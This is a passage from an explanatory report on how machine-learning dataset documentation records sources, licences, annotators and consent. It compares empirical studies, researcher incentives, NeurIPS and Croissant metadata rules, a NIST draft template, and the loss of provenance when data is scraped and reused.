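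Discussions of ethics are a poor substitute for records of consent. Wu and colleagues found some discussion of ethics, potential harms or broader impacts in 96 of their 238 papers, or 40%. When authors discussed privacy, they mostly explained how they had removed identifying details, for instance by checking street images for faces and number plates. Wu and colleagues found little about what dataset creators owe the people who contribute data, or about how to ask for consent. Blurring a face can protect a person, but it doesn't show whether she agreed to be photographed. The direct evidence on how often documentation covers consent is consistent but limited, and it depends mostly on two datasets out of 38.

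Licences are better documented, though the count depends heavily on where researchers look. Rondina and colleagues found licence terms on 79% of download pages. Arda and colleagues, who looked only in the papers themselves, found a licence in 24% of the checked papers and 19% of the others. Wu and colleagues searched the papers, supplementary files and hosting sites, and found no licence for 36 of the 238 papers according to their text, or 30 according to their table. The licence was in an appendix or supplement in 67% of papers and in the main text in only 23%.

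Software finds licences less often than human readers do. *Studying AI Act Mentions* cites a finding by Stalnaker and colleagues that 27.6% of datasets on Hugging Face declare a licence in machine-readable form. A licence also records what the publisher permits a company to do, so a speaker in the invented voice dataset could not use it to check what she had consented to.

### Machine learning compared with scientific journals

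Machine-learning researchers document their data at least as well as other scientists in some respects. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues compared 232 NeurIPS dataset papers from 2021 to 2023 with 4,041 papers from two journals that publish descriptions of datasets, *Scientific Data* and *Data in Brief*. The journal papers were a random sample from 2015 to mid-2023 and covered fields from medicine to climate science.

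The researchers used a language model to retrieve relevant passages and identify which kinds of information were present. They checked about 1% of the sample by hand. The method was right about 95% of the time for limitations and social concerns, 83% for profiles of the people in the data, and 72% for how creators validated their labels. That is accurate enough to trust the large differences below, but not gaps of one or two percentage points.

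| Information | Journals | NeurIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Social concerns, such as bias and privacy | 12.35% | 58.36% |
| Limits on where the data applies | 8.14% | 65.08% |
| Plans for maintenance | 0.42% | 53.88% |
| Results from a machine-learning model | 8.81% | 93.53% |
| Profile of the people in the data | 64.15% | 37.6% |
| Profile of the team that collected it | 3.91% | 2.59% |

The journal percentages for social concerns and profiles of the people in the data cover only the roughly 670 papers with data about people. NeurIPS authors discussed social concerns far more often than journal authors but were considerably less likely to say who the people were. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues suggest that health research explains much of the journals' lead in describing people, because doctors need patients' age and sex to judge whether a result applies to others. Health datasets are a small share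 of those at NeurIPS.

Coverage of social concerns also differed by journal, appearing in 17% of the relevant papers in *Scientific Data* and 4% of those in *Data in Brief*. Nearly all papers in both journals described the basic origin of their data. Across the sample, 97.4% explained how the authors collected the data, 96.1% gave the sources and equipment, and 97.2% recommended uses. As in the CroissantMiner papers, there is no gap between the documentation of use and collection at the most general level, and one appears only in information about the people involved.

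Researchers can also get different results from the same documents when they look for different things. Giner-Miguelez and colleagues found that 91% of the NeurIPS papers came with an attachment documenting the dataset. Wu and colleagues looked specifically for a datasheet and found one for 48% of papers in 2021, 62% in 2022 and 53% in 2023. Their larger sample shows no steady decline, which makes chance a more likely explanation for the drop in structured documentation that Bhardwaj and colleagues found.

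### The counts side by side

The table separates provenance from collection, which here includes labelling. "Supports" means a study found less provenance or collection information than model-facing information, and "Against" means it found about as much or more. "Gap only" means the provenance or collection information was often missing, but the study has no model-facing figure for comparison.

| Study | What it counted | Provenance | Collection | Consent |
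|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rondina and colleagues | 39 items on 100 download pages, 2023 or earlier | Not separated from collection | Supports: 53%, compared with 95% for earlier tasks | Supports: 2 of 38 datasets about people |
| Yang and colleagues | Sections and words in 7,433 dataset cards, March 2023 | Not separated from collection | Supports: 15% have a section on creation, 34% on structure | Not counted |
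| Kapitsaki, cited in *Studying AI Act Mentions* | 11,682 popular dataset cards | Gap only: 3.47% describe source data | No figure cited | No figure cited |
| Bhardwaj and colleagues | 18 elements for 30 NeurIPS datasets, 2021–2023 | Not scored separately | Against at the minimum standard: 93%, compared with 100% for purpose | Not scored separately |
| Wu and colleagues | Management practices in 238 NeurIPS papers, 2021–2023 | Gap only: reused data is often hard to trace | Mixed: detailed for data the authors gathered, but 13 of 41 papers omit the crowdwork site | Not counted |
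| Giner-Miguelez and colleagues | 4,041 journal papers, 2015–2023, and 232 NeurIPS papers, 2021–2023 | Against in journals: 96%, compared with 97% for uses | Against for the method in journals (97%); supports for the team (under 4% in both) | Not counted |
| Arda and colleagues | 30 fields in 602 papers, some from 2024–2025 | Against: 99–100%, compared with 100% for uses | Against for the method (99–100%); supports for the dates (21–26%) | Not counted |
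| Nayeem and Rafiei | Six criteria for 16 evaluation resources, 2018–2024 | Against for naming sources (all 16); supports for traceable metadata (5, compared with 11 for scoring rules) | Supports for annotators: 9 mention them, 12 mention scoring rules | Not counted |
| Muthu and Shalen | 22 items for four medical imaging datasets released before 2025 | Not counted in this sense | Supports for labelling: 8%, compared with 38% for splits | Not counted |
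| *TEDI* | Indicators for comparing dataset documentation, 2025 | Mixed: most datasets address it to some extent | Not scored separately | Gap only: largely absent for datasets scraped from the web or made from earlier ones |

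## What researchers are rewarded for writing down

One proposed explanation for the gap is that researchers' careers depend on citations, and information about models attracts more of them than information about sources. The argument has four steps:

1. Reviewers want evidence that a new dataset is useful, so its authors define a task, train some models on it and report the scores.
2. Other researchers try to beat those scores and cite the paper when they publish their results. To do this they need the task, format, splits and baseline.
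3. Citations help the authors get jobs and funding, so they concentrate on the documentation that leads to citations.
4. Tracing sources, recording consent and describing annotators also takes time but brings few extra citations, so authors do less of it.

If another group cuts the error rate on the invented voice clips from 9% to 8%, it can publish the result in a paper that will cite the dataset. If the makers write in the documentation that they never contacted the 162 speakers in the public videos, nobody can publish a paper based on that disclosure, and it might even put some users off.

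If the argument is right, we would expect authors to document whatever others need to get a score. Research papers fit this prediction fairly well. Nearly all the NeurIPS dataset papers that Giner-Miguelez and colleagues studied reported model results, and very few described the collection team. Download pages fit it less well, because most of those that Rondina and colleagues checked didn't recommend a way to split the data.

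The wording of dataset papers offers some support for this explanation. In 2021, researchers analysed the values expressed in computer vision dataset papers. They found that authors put efficiency ahead of care and model work ahead of data work. Authors also preferred datasets meant to apply everywhere to ones tied to a context, and presented themselves as impartial rather than describing their own standpoint. But authors write papers with reviewers in mind, so they may care about things they have learned to leave out.

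In a student thesis at Delft University of Technology, Scorția examined 75 of the most-cited papers from CVPR, a leading computer vision conference, and checked 60 datasets against 27 items about annotation. Nearly 30% of the relevant information was missing, and authors often left out how they had trained and screened annotators. Evidently a paper can become one of the most cited in its field without these details. The thesis doesn't show whether including them would have affected how often the papers were cited.

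### How practitioners describe the rewards

The best-known interviews on the subject are in *Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work* (Sambasivan, Kapania and colleagues, 2021). The title quotes an interviewee who worked on healthcare in India. Between May and July 2020, the researchers, all at Google, spoke to 53 people applying AI where mistakes can do serious harm, such as cancer detection, road safety and lending. Twenty-three worked in or on projects in India, 16 in the United States and 14 in four African countries.

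Interviewees described working on models as the way to gain prestige. Papers about models brought citations, which helped people compete for jobs and research placements, while improvements to a dataset were hard to track or reward. Clients and funders were also reluctant to pay for careful data collection and labelling. Computer science courses used clean practice datasets and rarely taught students how to collect or document data.

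Sambasivan and colleagues call the result a data cascade, in which an early data problem causes others that grow over time and often surface only after someone has built or deployed the model. In their sample, 92% had experienced at least one cascade and 45% two or more. Poor documentation between organisations set off cascades for 11 people (21%). One, a medical robotics worker, lost four months of data because metadata was missing and collaborators had changed the file structure without understanding the context. Another had to guess the timestamps on power plant records and matched the records to the wrong satellite images.

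A larger group, 32%, had cascades caused by "conflicting reward systems". These conflicts mostly affected the people who collected the data, rather than researchers under pressure to publish. Nurses, wildlife patrollers and farmers had to record data on top of their normal work, often for little or no extra pay. A community health worker in India said that keeping careful records had never raised a salary of 3,000 rupees a month. In a few cases, field workers made data up. The researchers discuss academic prestige separately, as a background influence, and give no figure for it.

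Only nine of the 53 interviewees worked in universities, while 28 worked in startups. The interviews are therefore good evidence that AI projects undervalue data work, but weaker evidence that citations determine what authors put in a dataset paper.

For *A Taxonomy of Challenges to Curating Fair Datasets* (2024), Zhao, Scheuerman and colleagues interviewed 30 people between November 2023 and March 2024, all of whom had built at least one dataset with fairness as a goal. They began by recruiting people who had created public datasets. Interviewees said that their field didn't regard datasets as significant contributions and that few conferences prioritized them, even after NeurIPS created its datasets track. One called data "kind of a second-class citizen in ML research". The interviews support the claim that researchers get little reward for dataset work, although the sample leans towards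 North America and Europe.

More recent work tends to start from this idea. In *Reimagining Data Work*, Gao, Jungs de Almeida and colleagues (2026) assume that data workers' labour is invisible and undervalued, then describe annotation workshops with journalists and activists as an alternative. Their study is useful for understanding how to organise the work differently, but it doesn't test whether low rewards cause poor documentation.

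### Indifference, lack of time, or lack of access

Even if rewards are low, authors could leave out sourcing information for different reasons. They may not think it matters. They may think it matters but have too little time to write it down, or get too little credit for doing so. Or they may never have had it, because a client, vendor or subcontractor keeps it. Training might help authors who don't think sourcing matters, and funding or promotion criteria might help those who lack time or credit. Neither would help an author who needs a different contract because the vendor refuses to share the information.

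*Understanding Machine Learning Practitioners' Data Documentation Perceptions, Needs, Challenges, and Desiderata* (Heger, Marquis and colleagues, 2022) contains the clearest signs of indifference. In the summer of 2020, the researchers interviewed 14 people at one large technology company and asked them to answer all 51 datasheet questions about a dataset they had recently worked with. Participants mostly wanted to know whether the company had approved a dataset for a given use, and tended to treat other details as optional. They didn't connect the questions with the harm a dataset might do until an interviewer prompted them, in some cases more than once. Five answered some version of "no" when asked whether there were tasks the data shouldn't be used for. One objected to the question about effects on the people in the data, arguing that any dataset could be abused.

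Time and credit mattered too. "Nobody rewards me for filling out paperwork," one participant said. Of the 11 datasheets the researchers analysed, only one gave consistently detailed answers, and its author spent five or six hours on it. Other participants reported spending between 30 minutes and three hours. Twelve of the 14 participants had chosen datasets that would stay inside the company, so a desire for citations can't explain their short answers. The same neglect seems to arise wherever documentation competes with work that employers value more.

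Heger and colleagues warn against treating the exercise as a trial of datasheets. Participants were unpaid volunteers who received every question at once in a 15-page file, without the advice to answer each group of questions at the relevant stage. Indifference to provenance can also be temporary. One team came to value provenance records after someone built a model on a dataset that had none. A team member described the data as "useless just because there was no documentation on it", and the team then began keeping its own provenance file with each dataset.

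The people Zhao and colleagues interviewed had chosen to build datasets with fairness in mind, so indifference is a poor explanation in their case. They talked mainly about money and time. One offered medical experts $75 to $100 an hour to label X-rays and similar scans and still struggled to recruit them. Another spent two years downloading data by hand because the source did not allow scraping. Several found it hard to convince funders that such work was worth the cost, and one said that no organisation they knew of wanted to pay for yearly maintenance. These complaints are about making datasets and only indirectly about documenting them. Writing an honest sentence about where the data came from takes no funding, and a team that can afford to recruit varied annotators could still forget to describe them.

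Some of Zhao's interviewees also lacked the facts. Vendors can refuse to tell clients who the annotators are, including where they live. One curator thought the vendor's pay was fair across countries but couldn't get exact figures because they were confidential. Another pointed out that in some countries it may be illegal to ask annotators about parts of their personal lives. A conscientious curator in any of these positions would have to leave some datasheet questions unanswered.

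Information can also go missing within one company. Many of the participants in Heger's study who used data at a late stage could not say how, when or from whom their colleagues had obtained it. They trusted the earlier team to have followed the rules. Software engineers at the earlier stages struggled instead with questions about labelling. Only one of the 14 participants asked a colleague to confirm an answer. The others left blanks or wrote that they were unsure, so the information was missing partly because they did not ask for it.

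### What data workers know

Annotators and their managers hold much of the missing information. In *Documenting Computer Vision Datasets*, Miceli, Yang and colleagues (2021) studied two companies that collect and label images for clients, one in Buenos Aires and one in Sofia. They observed the work in 2019 and held 30 interviews with data workers and computer vision practitioners. The Sofia company had three salaried employees and about 60 contractors, who were paid per picture or annotation, and its clients were mostly in North America and western Europe.

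Clients decided the categories, and workers in doubt often relied on their managers' judgement. A label could therefore reflect the client's, the manager's or the annotator's decision, and the finished file would not show whose. The researchers identified four obstacles to documenting this: the number of people involved, the different purposes and forms of documentation, the perception that it is a burden, and documents that are hard to understand. The list includes both lack of access and lack of time because a busy company that relies on several others has both problems.

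*Documenting Data Production Processes* (Miceli, Yang and colleagues, 2022), a follow-up study, examined what the workers wanted. It combined 33 interviews with five design workshops over two and a half years. Workers wanted documentation to tell them about their tasks, teams and pay, and to carry their comments back to the client. A datasheet that the client writes at the end for future model builders would not help workers who needed an explanation before they started. Both studies draw on fieldwork at companies in the same two cities in 2019, so they are closer to one long investigation than to two independent findings.

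Data workers may also have reasons not to report problems. In *The Data-Production Dispositif*, Miceli and Posada (2022) analysed 210 instruction documents for data workers and 55 interviews with workers, managers and clients. They conclude that insecure conditions and economic dependence lead workers to obey instructions. An annotator who thinks a category makes no sense may apply it anyway without telling the client, who then has no doubts to record.

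Workers can sometimes supply the information when asked. For *Mapping Data Labour Supply Chain in Africa* (2025), a workers' union and the organisation PersonalData.IO spent seven months collecting information about the data-labelling industry. Members mapped companies from their own knowledge and experience, and the union then sent a questionnaire through its network. A project like this can show which companies do the work, but connecting a company with a particular dataset would require further records.

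### Telling the explanations apart

Interviews can't fully separate these explanations. People may find it easier to tell a researcher they had no time than to admit they didn't care, and those who agree to talk about data work probably care more than most.

Some of the NeurIPS papers that Wu and colleagues read did not name the site that recruited their crowdworkers. Authors who hired the workers directly must have known the name and could have given it in a word or two, so lack of time or access doesn't explain the omission well. Most likely it didn't occur to them that a reader would want to know. Most papers in the CroissantMiner study also left out when the data was collected, probably for the same reason, at least where authors had gathered the data themselves.

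When a vendor sets annotators' pay, the author may have no way to find out what it was. The makers should know why they chose one source over another, but a full account of their reasons takes hours to write. It's quite possible, then, that all three explanations are correct for different items, and that "missing documentation" has no single cause.

Researchers could test whether facts are missing from documentation because of indifference or lack of access by asking people who recently published dataset papers for those facts. If most replied the same day with the collection dates and the name of the crowdwork site, they already had the information. If they had to forward the question to a vendor who declined to answer, access was the problem. The test would work best during data collection, because someone who never thought to note the dates may not remember them two years later, and indifference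 would then look the same as lack of access.

An experiment could test whether authors leave out where their data came from because they overlook it or because they get little credit for including it. A conference could send some authors a short reminder of the missing details and offer others the same reminder plus a reward, such as a prize or paid time. If authors filled most of the gaps after the reminder alone, they had overlooked the information. If they did so only when offered a reward, they had known about the gaps but given other work priority. Details that stayed missing in both groups would probably be those the authors couldn't get.

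### Showing that a dataset is useful

Authors have good reason to write so much about models, because a dataset paper has to show that the dataset is useful. Reviewers need some basis for choosing between submissions, and readers need a reason to download the files. On this view, the 100% reporting rate for purpose and suitability in the NeurIPS study is not a sign of bad priorities, and only the omission of other information needs explaining.

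The demand for usefulness can work against careful datasets. Zhao and colleagues found that curators often have to compare a new dataset with existing ones. One curator, who had built a geographically diverse dataset, had nothing fair to compare it with and described the result as "arguing in circles". Reviewers may also treat low agreement between annotators as a sign of poor quality, even if the curator wanted to record a range of opinions.

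NeurIPS authors often put their licence in an appendix or supplement. They could evidently list their sources there too, so lack of space is a weak excuse for leaving them out.

Sourcing information also helps make a dataset useful. Practitioners told Sambasivan and colleagues that they needed to know the equipment, origin, weather, time and collection process to judge whether data suited their purpose. A team working on criminal justice in India had to reject potentially relevant data because this information was missing. An aquaculture team in the United States kept field notes detailed enough to include the time of a lunch break, and that entry saved a large part of a dataset when something went wrong later.

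Researchers competing on a benchmark can do without practical details about the data's sources because they all use the same test data, but someone who wants to use the model in a different hospital or season needs them. The citation argument can therefore explain why authors leave these details out, since the readers who cite a paper most may not be the ones who need them. Consent is a harder case because it would make no difference to a speech recogniser's error rate, so an author could prove a dataset useful without mentioning it.

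### Are positionality statements a fair test of care?

No dataset in the final NeurIPS sample included the positionality statement that the rubric required. There is a reasonable case for asking for one. Zhao's interviewees had to decide how to divide the world into regions and whether to accept medical records that list only two genders. People with different backgrounds might well have chosen differently, and readers who know who made a choice may notice what it leaves out.

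But the same interviewees found it hard to say how their perspective had affected the finished dataset. A statement of the authors' nationality, gender and profession leaves the reader to guess at that effect. The statement takes a few minutes to write, so a careless team could include one and a team that had spent years on fair collection could leave it out. Some authors may also have good reasons not to publish private details.

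In their 2021 study, Miceli and colleagues recommend a broader practice they call reflexivity, in which the people involved examine together how their social positions, discipline and working relationships shape the data. They explicitly distinguish this from personal introspection. At the companies they studied, engineers could have written a sincere paragraph about their own backgrounds without mentioning that the client had dictated the categories.

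The zero in the NeurIPS study is therefore weak evidence that authors don't care. A fairer test would check whether documentation records who chose the categories, which alternatives they rejected, and whether annotators could challenge the instructions. One of Zhao's interviewees described quality filters that removed African American and Hispanic American vernacular from text data because it wasn't "perfect English". A reader could spot that problem from a plain description of the filter, whoever wrote it.

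## How templates and required fields shape the record

Authors tend to document whatever a form has a field for, especially if software can fill it in. Software can read the number of rows, the columns, the file types and often the training and test splits from the files. But someone has to write down how the creators found the people in the data and what those people agreed to, and may never do so unless a form requires it or a reviewer asks. If this explanation is right, documentation would say more about model use than about sourcing even if authors cared equally about both.

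Counts from hosting platforms partly support the idea that templates shape what gets documented. Rondina and colleagues found that repositories differed most on items that some sites build into every page. But only 15% of the Hugging Face dataset cards that Yang and colleagues examined had a section on how the creators made the dataset, even though the site's suggested template includes one. Evidently, a template field has little effect if creators can skip it.

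### What Croissant describes

In 2024, MLCommons, a consortium of AI companies and researchers, released version 1.0 of Croissant, a machine-readable metadata format. *Croissant Baker* (Al Attrach, Fani and colleagues, 2026) divides the core of the format into four parts. The first holds general details such as the name, licence and creators. The second lists the files, and the third describes the data's structure, such as the columns in a table and the type of value in each. The fourth covers training and test splits and labels.

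A Croissant file lets common machine-learning software load a dataset without new code. Hugging Face, Kaggle and OpenML generate the file automatically. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that helped write the latest version of the format, counts more than 800,000 datasets with Croissant metadata on Hugging Face. In March 2023, more than two thirds of the datasets on that site had an empty card or none. The platform generates most of the new metadata, so it isn't a sign that creators have become more diligent.

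In the core, every column needs either a fixed value or a "source". This easily misread term means the file and column where a program should look for the values, so an author can complete every "source" entry without saying where the data came from.

The core reflects its designers' aim of making data easy to load. Because people choose the fields, templates partly reflect the rewards that favour model work.

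Croissant's responsible-AI extension is the main place for information about people and origins. Google Research's launch announcement, *Croissant*, lists data labelling and managing data over its lifetime among the extension's purposes. MLCommons' *Croissant Format Specification* presents it as a way to publish documentation such as data cards in machine-readable form. Of the 20 responsible-AI fields that Arda and colleagues used, five concern collection, including the raw source and the dates, and six concern annotation, including who the annotators were. The extension can therefore hold a lot of sourcing information, although none of those fields is for consent.

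Version 1.1, released in February 2026, comes closer. Publishers can now attach tags such as "General Research Use" from the Data Use Ontology, a standard vocabulary for permitted uses. According to MLCommons (2026), programs can use these tags to find consent restrictions. A company's software could then reject voices that people had recorded only for research. But a tag gives only the permitted use, not how the creators obtained consent, from whom or in what words. If the university group put one research tag on its 10,000 voice clips, nobody could tell from it that 162 of the speakers had never consented.

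### An automatic field and a written one

Al Attrach and colleagues include sample metadata for a demonstration version of MIMIC-IV, a database of hospital records. These are two of its entries, slightly shortened:

```
"name": "admittime",  "dataType": "sc:DateTime"

"rai:personalSensitiveInformation":
    "De-identified per HIPAA Safe Harbor"
```

The software produced the first entry by opening the table of hospital admissions, finding a column called "admittime" and detecting that it held dates and times. The second entry, which a person typed, means that the publishers removed identifying details by a method set out in US health-privacy rules. Software could search the table for leftover names, but it couldn't determine which rule the publishers had followed. Even the typed entry doesn't show whether the patients agreed to the use of their records.

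Software can fill in some facts about collection that people would otherwise have to write. Medical scanners store the type of scan and some of the settings in the image file, and heart monitors store how often they took a reading, so software can recover both. If the contractor's recording app had stored the date and a consent-form number with each voice clip, software could copy those into the metadata too, though the number wouldn't prove that anyone had signed the form.

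### Testing the explanation on NeurIPS

NeurIPS has changed its rules several times since 2021, which allows a rough test. The table combines the history in *Datasheets Aren't Enough*, the track organisers' account in *NeurIPS Datasets & Benchmarks* (Aroyo, Locatello and colleagues, 2025), and the NeurIPS rules for 2026.

| Year | Rule | Who supplies the information |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | Datasheets and similar forms encouraged; web address and licence required | Authors |
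| 2024 | Croissant file encouraged | Mostly authors, with early tools that many found burdensome |
| 2025 | Croissant file required | Usually the hosting platform |
| 2026 | Responsible-AI fields required in the Croissant file | Authors |

When NeurIPS encouraged datasheets but didn't require them, about half of the papers Wu and colleagues counted from 2021 to 2023 had one. After NeurIPS required Croissant, Al Attrach and colleagues could retrieve a Croissant file for 426 of the 497 papers accepted in 2025, or 86%. Of the 425 papers with a public link to their data, 423 had a file. Of the 71 papers without a file, 69 gave no public link to a dataset, often because they presented a method or a testing procedure.

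The jump fits the explanation, but NeurIPS made the file compulsory when platforms had made it nearly effortless to produce, so either change could have caused the jump. GitHub and Zenodo don't generate the file for NeurIPS authors, yet all 23 papers with data on those two sites had one. A requirement can apparently work without automation, at least among accepted papers, whose authors had a strong reason to comply.

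Differences between conferences are harder to attribute to documentation rules. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* used a language model to assess up to 100 dataset papers a year from each of several conferences. From 2022 to 2024, CVPR, which had no documentation rules, had the smallest share of papers with annotation guidelines and quality checks. But ICML and ICLR did better, and they didn't require a checklist or datasheet for datasets either. Habits in computer vision may matter as much as CVPR's lack of rules.

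The figure of 426 files doesn't measure sourcing detail, because Al Attrach and colleagues checked whether a program could fetch each file, not what its authors had written about the data's origins. In 2025 authors didn't have to complete the responsible-AI fields. For the voice clips, a file could list every recording and its length and pass the automatic checks while omitting the contractor and the public videos.

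### What NeurIPS requires in 2026

The core fields that NeurIPS requires in 2026 are still mostly technical. They include the dataset's name, web address and licence, the Croissant version, a list of the files, a description of the data's structure, and codes that help programs read this information. The minimum fields do not include the creators' names.

Authors must also complete eight responsible-AI fields:

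| Field | What authors should provide |
|---|---|
| Data limitations | Gaps, quality problems and uses to avoid |
| Data biases | Known or suspected skews, and how they may affect models |
| Personal or sensitive information | Which kinds are present, such as age, health or political beliefs |
| Data use cases | What the data is meant to measure, with evidence, and which uses the authors have validated |
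| Social impact | Possible benefits and harms, and any steps to reduce the harms |
| Synthetic data | Whether the dataset includes any |
| Source datasets | Addresses of the datasets from which the authors derived this one |
| Provenance activities | How, when and where they collected the data; how they cleaned and labelled it; which people, programs and platforms did the work |

Consent is not among these fields, and the guidance in NeurIPS's *Croissant RAI Metadata Editor*, an online tool for filling them in, doesn't mention it either. The guidance does include instructions to give the "legal and ethical basis" for including sensitive information and to say whether an ethics board reviewed any medical data, so a careful author could describe consent there. It is more direct about data workers, for whom authors should give location and language background and, for crowdworkers, the platform,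 screening criteria and pay.

In *Responsible AI metadata requirements for the Evaluations and Datasets Track NeurIPS 2026*, Vanschoren, Palla and colleagues (2026) justify the new rule by the needs of researchers who use the data, and aim to reduce misuse, biased results and misleading conclusions. Someone with those aims will naturally ask about collection dates and annotators, which affect results, but may not think to ask whether the people in the data consented.

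The 2026 rule is a better test than the 2025 one because the new fields are compulsory but hosting platforms don't fill them in. Missing answers can lead to rejection. If forms shape what authors record, far more datasets should now have collection dates, which only about a quarter of the papers in the CroissantMiner study gave. Crowdwork platforms and annotators' backgrounds should also appear more often, while mentions of consent should remain rare.

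An auditor could check this by comparing the 2025 and 2026 submissions. She would have to read both the Croissant files and the papers, because authors may use a field to point to a section of the paper. She would also need to judge the answers, since an entry such as "collected online in 2025" fills the field but gives little useful information.

### The NIST draft

*Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), proposes a voluntary template for datasets that does include consent. NIST hopes the template will become the basis of an international standard. It released the draft in July 2026 and may still change it in response to comments.

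The basic template has seven broad fields, and only the one that identifies the dataset is required. A more detailed "default profile" marks each field as required, recommended or optional, and the marking sometimes depends on the dataset. A publisher can leave every recommended field empty and still claim to conform.

| Information | NeurIPS, 2026 | NIST default profile, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
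| Licence | Required | Required if outsiders can get the data under specific terms |
| Evidence that the data suits its purpose | Required, under use cases | Required if the dataset has a defined use |
| Size and splits | No separate minimum field | Optional |
| Personal information | Required | Required if the publisher knows the data includes any that identifies people |
| Where the data came from | Required, under source datasets and provenance activities | Recommended |
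| When the creators collected it | Part of provenance activities | Optional |
| Annotators | Part of provenance activities | Recommended |
| Consent | No field | Recommended if the collection method would require informed consent; optional in a second field |

The draft recommends describing data sources but makes size and splits optional, so it doesn't consistently favour model builders. However, consent has a weaker status than the licence or the evidence of suitability, and publishers have a lot of discretion over whether its condition applies. The university group would probably describe the consent form that 250 speakers signed. But it might decide that public videos required no consent, in which case it could leave out the other 162 people and still follow the recommendation.

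A section can also omit part of what its required heading names. The default profile requires "Composition and provenance", but under the draft, a required heading only has to contain something. For a dataset with no personal information and no particular time span, the publisher could describe the file types and leave out the provenance.

Amironesei and Dunietz allow this much discretion because details about training data can expose the people in it, and they advise publishers to weigh that risk against readers' need for information. The risk is a good reason not to name the 250 speakers, but a weaker reason to withhold the blank consent form or the month of recording.

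### What automatic tools can fill in

Writing metadata takes effort even when platforms help. Arda and colleagues cite a survey in which 16% of authors in the 2025 track reported trouble with submission, mainly with hosting and Croissant files. Researchers have therefore built tools that draft documentation from the data files or from papers.

Croissant Baker generates metadata from a dataset's files. It runs on the user's own computer, so it can be used on hospital records that nobody may upload. In one test, Al Attrach and colleagues ran it on 25 datasets from the 2025 NeurIPS track. It produced valid metadata for 24 of them, and its data types matched the dataset authors' own metadata for 97.9% of the 235 columns and other fields compared. It described the full MIMIC-IV database, which is nearly 10 gigabytes, in 13 seconds.

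That agreement covers matters such as whether a column holds whole numbers or text. The researchers say that even the creator and licence can't be safely inferred from the files alone, so the user has to supply both. They recommend datasheets or data cards for describing how the creators collected the data.

Automatically generated structural fields can also be wrong. In the same researchers' comparison, Hugging Face's automatic metadata described five separate hospital tables as a single training split. Kaggle's listed four columns as dates, although they held the number of minutes since a patient's admission.

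CroissantMiner works from research papers, so it can find facts that the data files lack. Arda and colleagues tested language models on 88 papers, comparing their output with answers that people had checked. The best system scored 0.71 out of 1 across all 30 fields. On the responsible-AI fields, the models' errors were often incomplete answers or information in the wrong field. Newer models will probably do better.

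However, they can't supply information that the papers leave out. Across all 102 checked papers, the text had no answer for 36% of the responsible-AI entries and 12% of the core entries, so a perfect system would leave those fields blank.

*MetaGAI* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on a similar task, writing model and data cards from 2,541 papers. On average, the models filled in more than 70% of the expected content for topics that papers cover explicitly, such as performance results, but less than half for ethics and maintenance. Their data cards were also worse than their model cards. *MetaGAI* attributes this difference to papers that treat datasets as secondary and describe them only briefly.

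In one experiment, Zhang and colleagues gave the best model each project's GitHub and Hugging Face pages as well as the paper, and two human raters scored its cards almost the same as before. The researchers conclude that the model was limited by its ability to find and combine scattered information, rather than by a lack of sources. But they had used the same three documents, and other language models, to produce the reference cards. A fact missing from all three documents would be missing from the reference card too, so the experiment can't show how much information nobody had written down.

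Better tools will help most with facts that someone recorded in an inconvenient place, such as an appendix or a laboratory website. They may also recover some facts that nobody recorded, such as by matching the 4,000 clips to the public videos they came from. But consent can't be determined from a recording, and if the only evidence is a box of signed forms in the contractor's office, a model that reads everything online won't find it.

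### Do required fields lead to empty answers?

Authors can satisfy a requirement with a stock phrase. *Datasheets Aren't Enough* argues that authors often supply vague metadata and that reviewers lack the time, tools or guidance to use it, so checks on it risk becoming "mere procedural formalities". Language models may make this worse. In the MetaGAI project, three models drafted each card independently, and their drafts were especially similar on ethical considerations. Zhang and colleagues found that the models produced similar placeholder text mostly because the sources contained little on the subject. An author could paste in such text, and a program that checks for missing fields would accept it.

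*Datasheets Aren't Enough* proposes scoring dataset quality with DataRubrics, a scheme of ten dimensions that include annotators, annotation guidelines and quality checks. Assessors choose among defined categories, give their reasons and cite the relevant passage of the dataset's paper. They can't award credit just because a section exists.

Scoring quality is difficult. Experts applied the scheme to 100 NeurIPS papers, and a second expert checked each set of labels. When the researchers re-examined 100 of the labels using a language model, 26% were still wrong. The scheme would also miss much of the gap in sourcing information. Its "data sources" dimension covers whether people or machines produced the content, and none of the ten dimensions covers consent, so a dataset could score well on all of them without any record of whether its speakers had agreed.

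Required fields at least make omissions easier to notice. A reader has to go through a whole paper to be sure it omits the date of data collection. An empty date field takes a second to notice, and a program can count empty fields across thousands of datasets. Even "N/A" gives a reviewer something to question. Required fields don't help with false answers, which look the same as true ones.

The 2026 NeurIPS rules have no consent field, so an auditor who wants to know how many datasets lack consent must search the other fields and the papers for any mention of it. A separate field could offer "yes", "no", "unknown" and "not about people" as answers, with space for the wording of the agreement. Most authors would complete it in a minute. Some would have to answer "unknown", and anyone could then count those datasets.

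## How scraping and reuse lose information about sources and consent

Scraping, which means copying material from websites with a program, collects files without any contact with the people who made them or appear in them. Many dataset creators would therefore have to write "unknown" in a consent field, because nobody asked those people. Other facts, such as a clip's web address or licence, are available at first but get lost when someone copies, filters or merges the dataset. A better template could preserve these details, but it can't fill in consent that nobody asked for.

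### One video on its way to a training mixture

Suppose a woman in Cardiff uploads to YouTube a video of herself telling a ghost story. The table shows what could happen to her recording over four steps.

| Step | What people do with the recording | What can disappear |
|---|---|---|
| From upload to crawl | A program copies the soundtrack and captions and notes the web address and date | Her description of the video, her account settings, and any sign that she later deleted it |
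| From crawl to filtered dataset | A research group cuts the soundtrack into short clips, drops those with music and renumbers the files | The web address, and the reasons for dropping clips |
| From filtered to derived dataset | A second group adds audiobooks and computer-made transcripts, then puts one licence on everything | Which clips came from videos, and the terms of each source |
| From derived dataset to training mixture | A developer combines the result with dozens of other datasets | Nearly everything except the names of the largest collections |

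Someone who uploads a video to YouTube agrees to its terms of service. Longpre, Singh and colleagues (2024) explain in *Bridging the Data Provenance Gap Across Text, Speech, and Video* that these terms let Google use videos for purposes connected to its business but forbid outsiders to crawl the site, even if the uploader has chosen a permissive licence. Accepting the terms does not amount to consenting to appear in a stranger's speech dataset.

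Small losses add up over a chain like this:

In this example with invented rates, each of the four steps has an 80% chance of keeping a clip's source record. Of 10,000 clips, about 8,000 still have a record after the first step, 6,400 after the second, 5,120 after the third, and 4,100 after the fourth.

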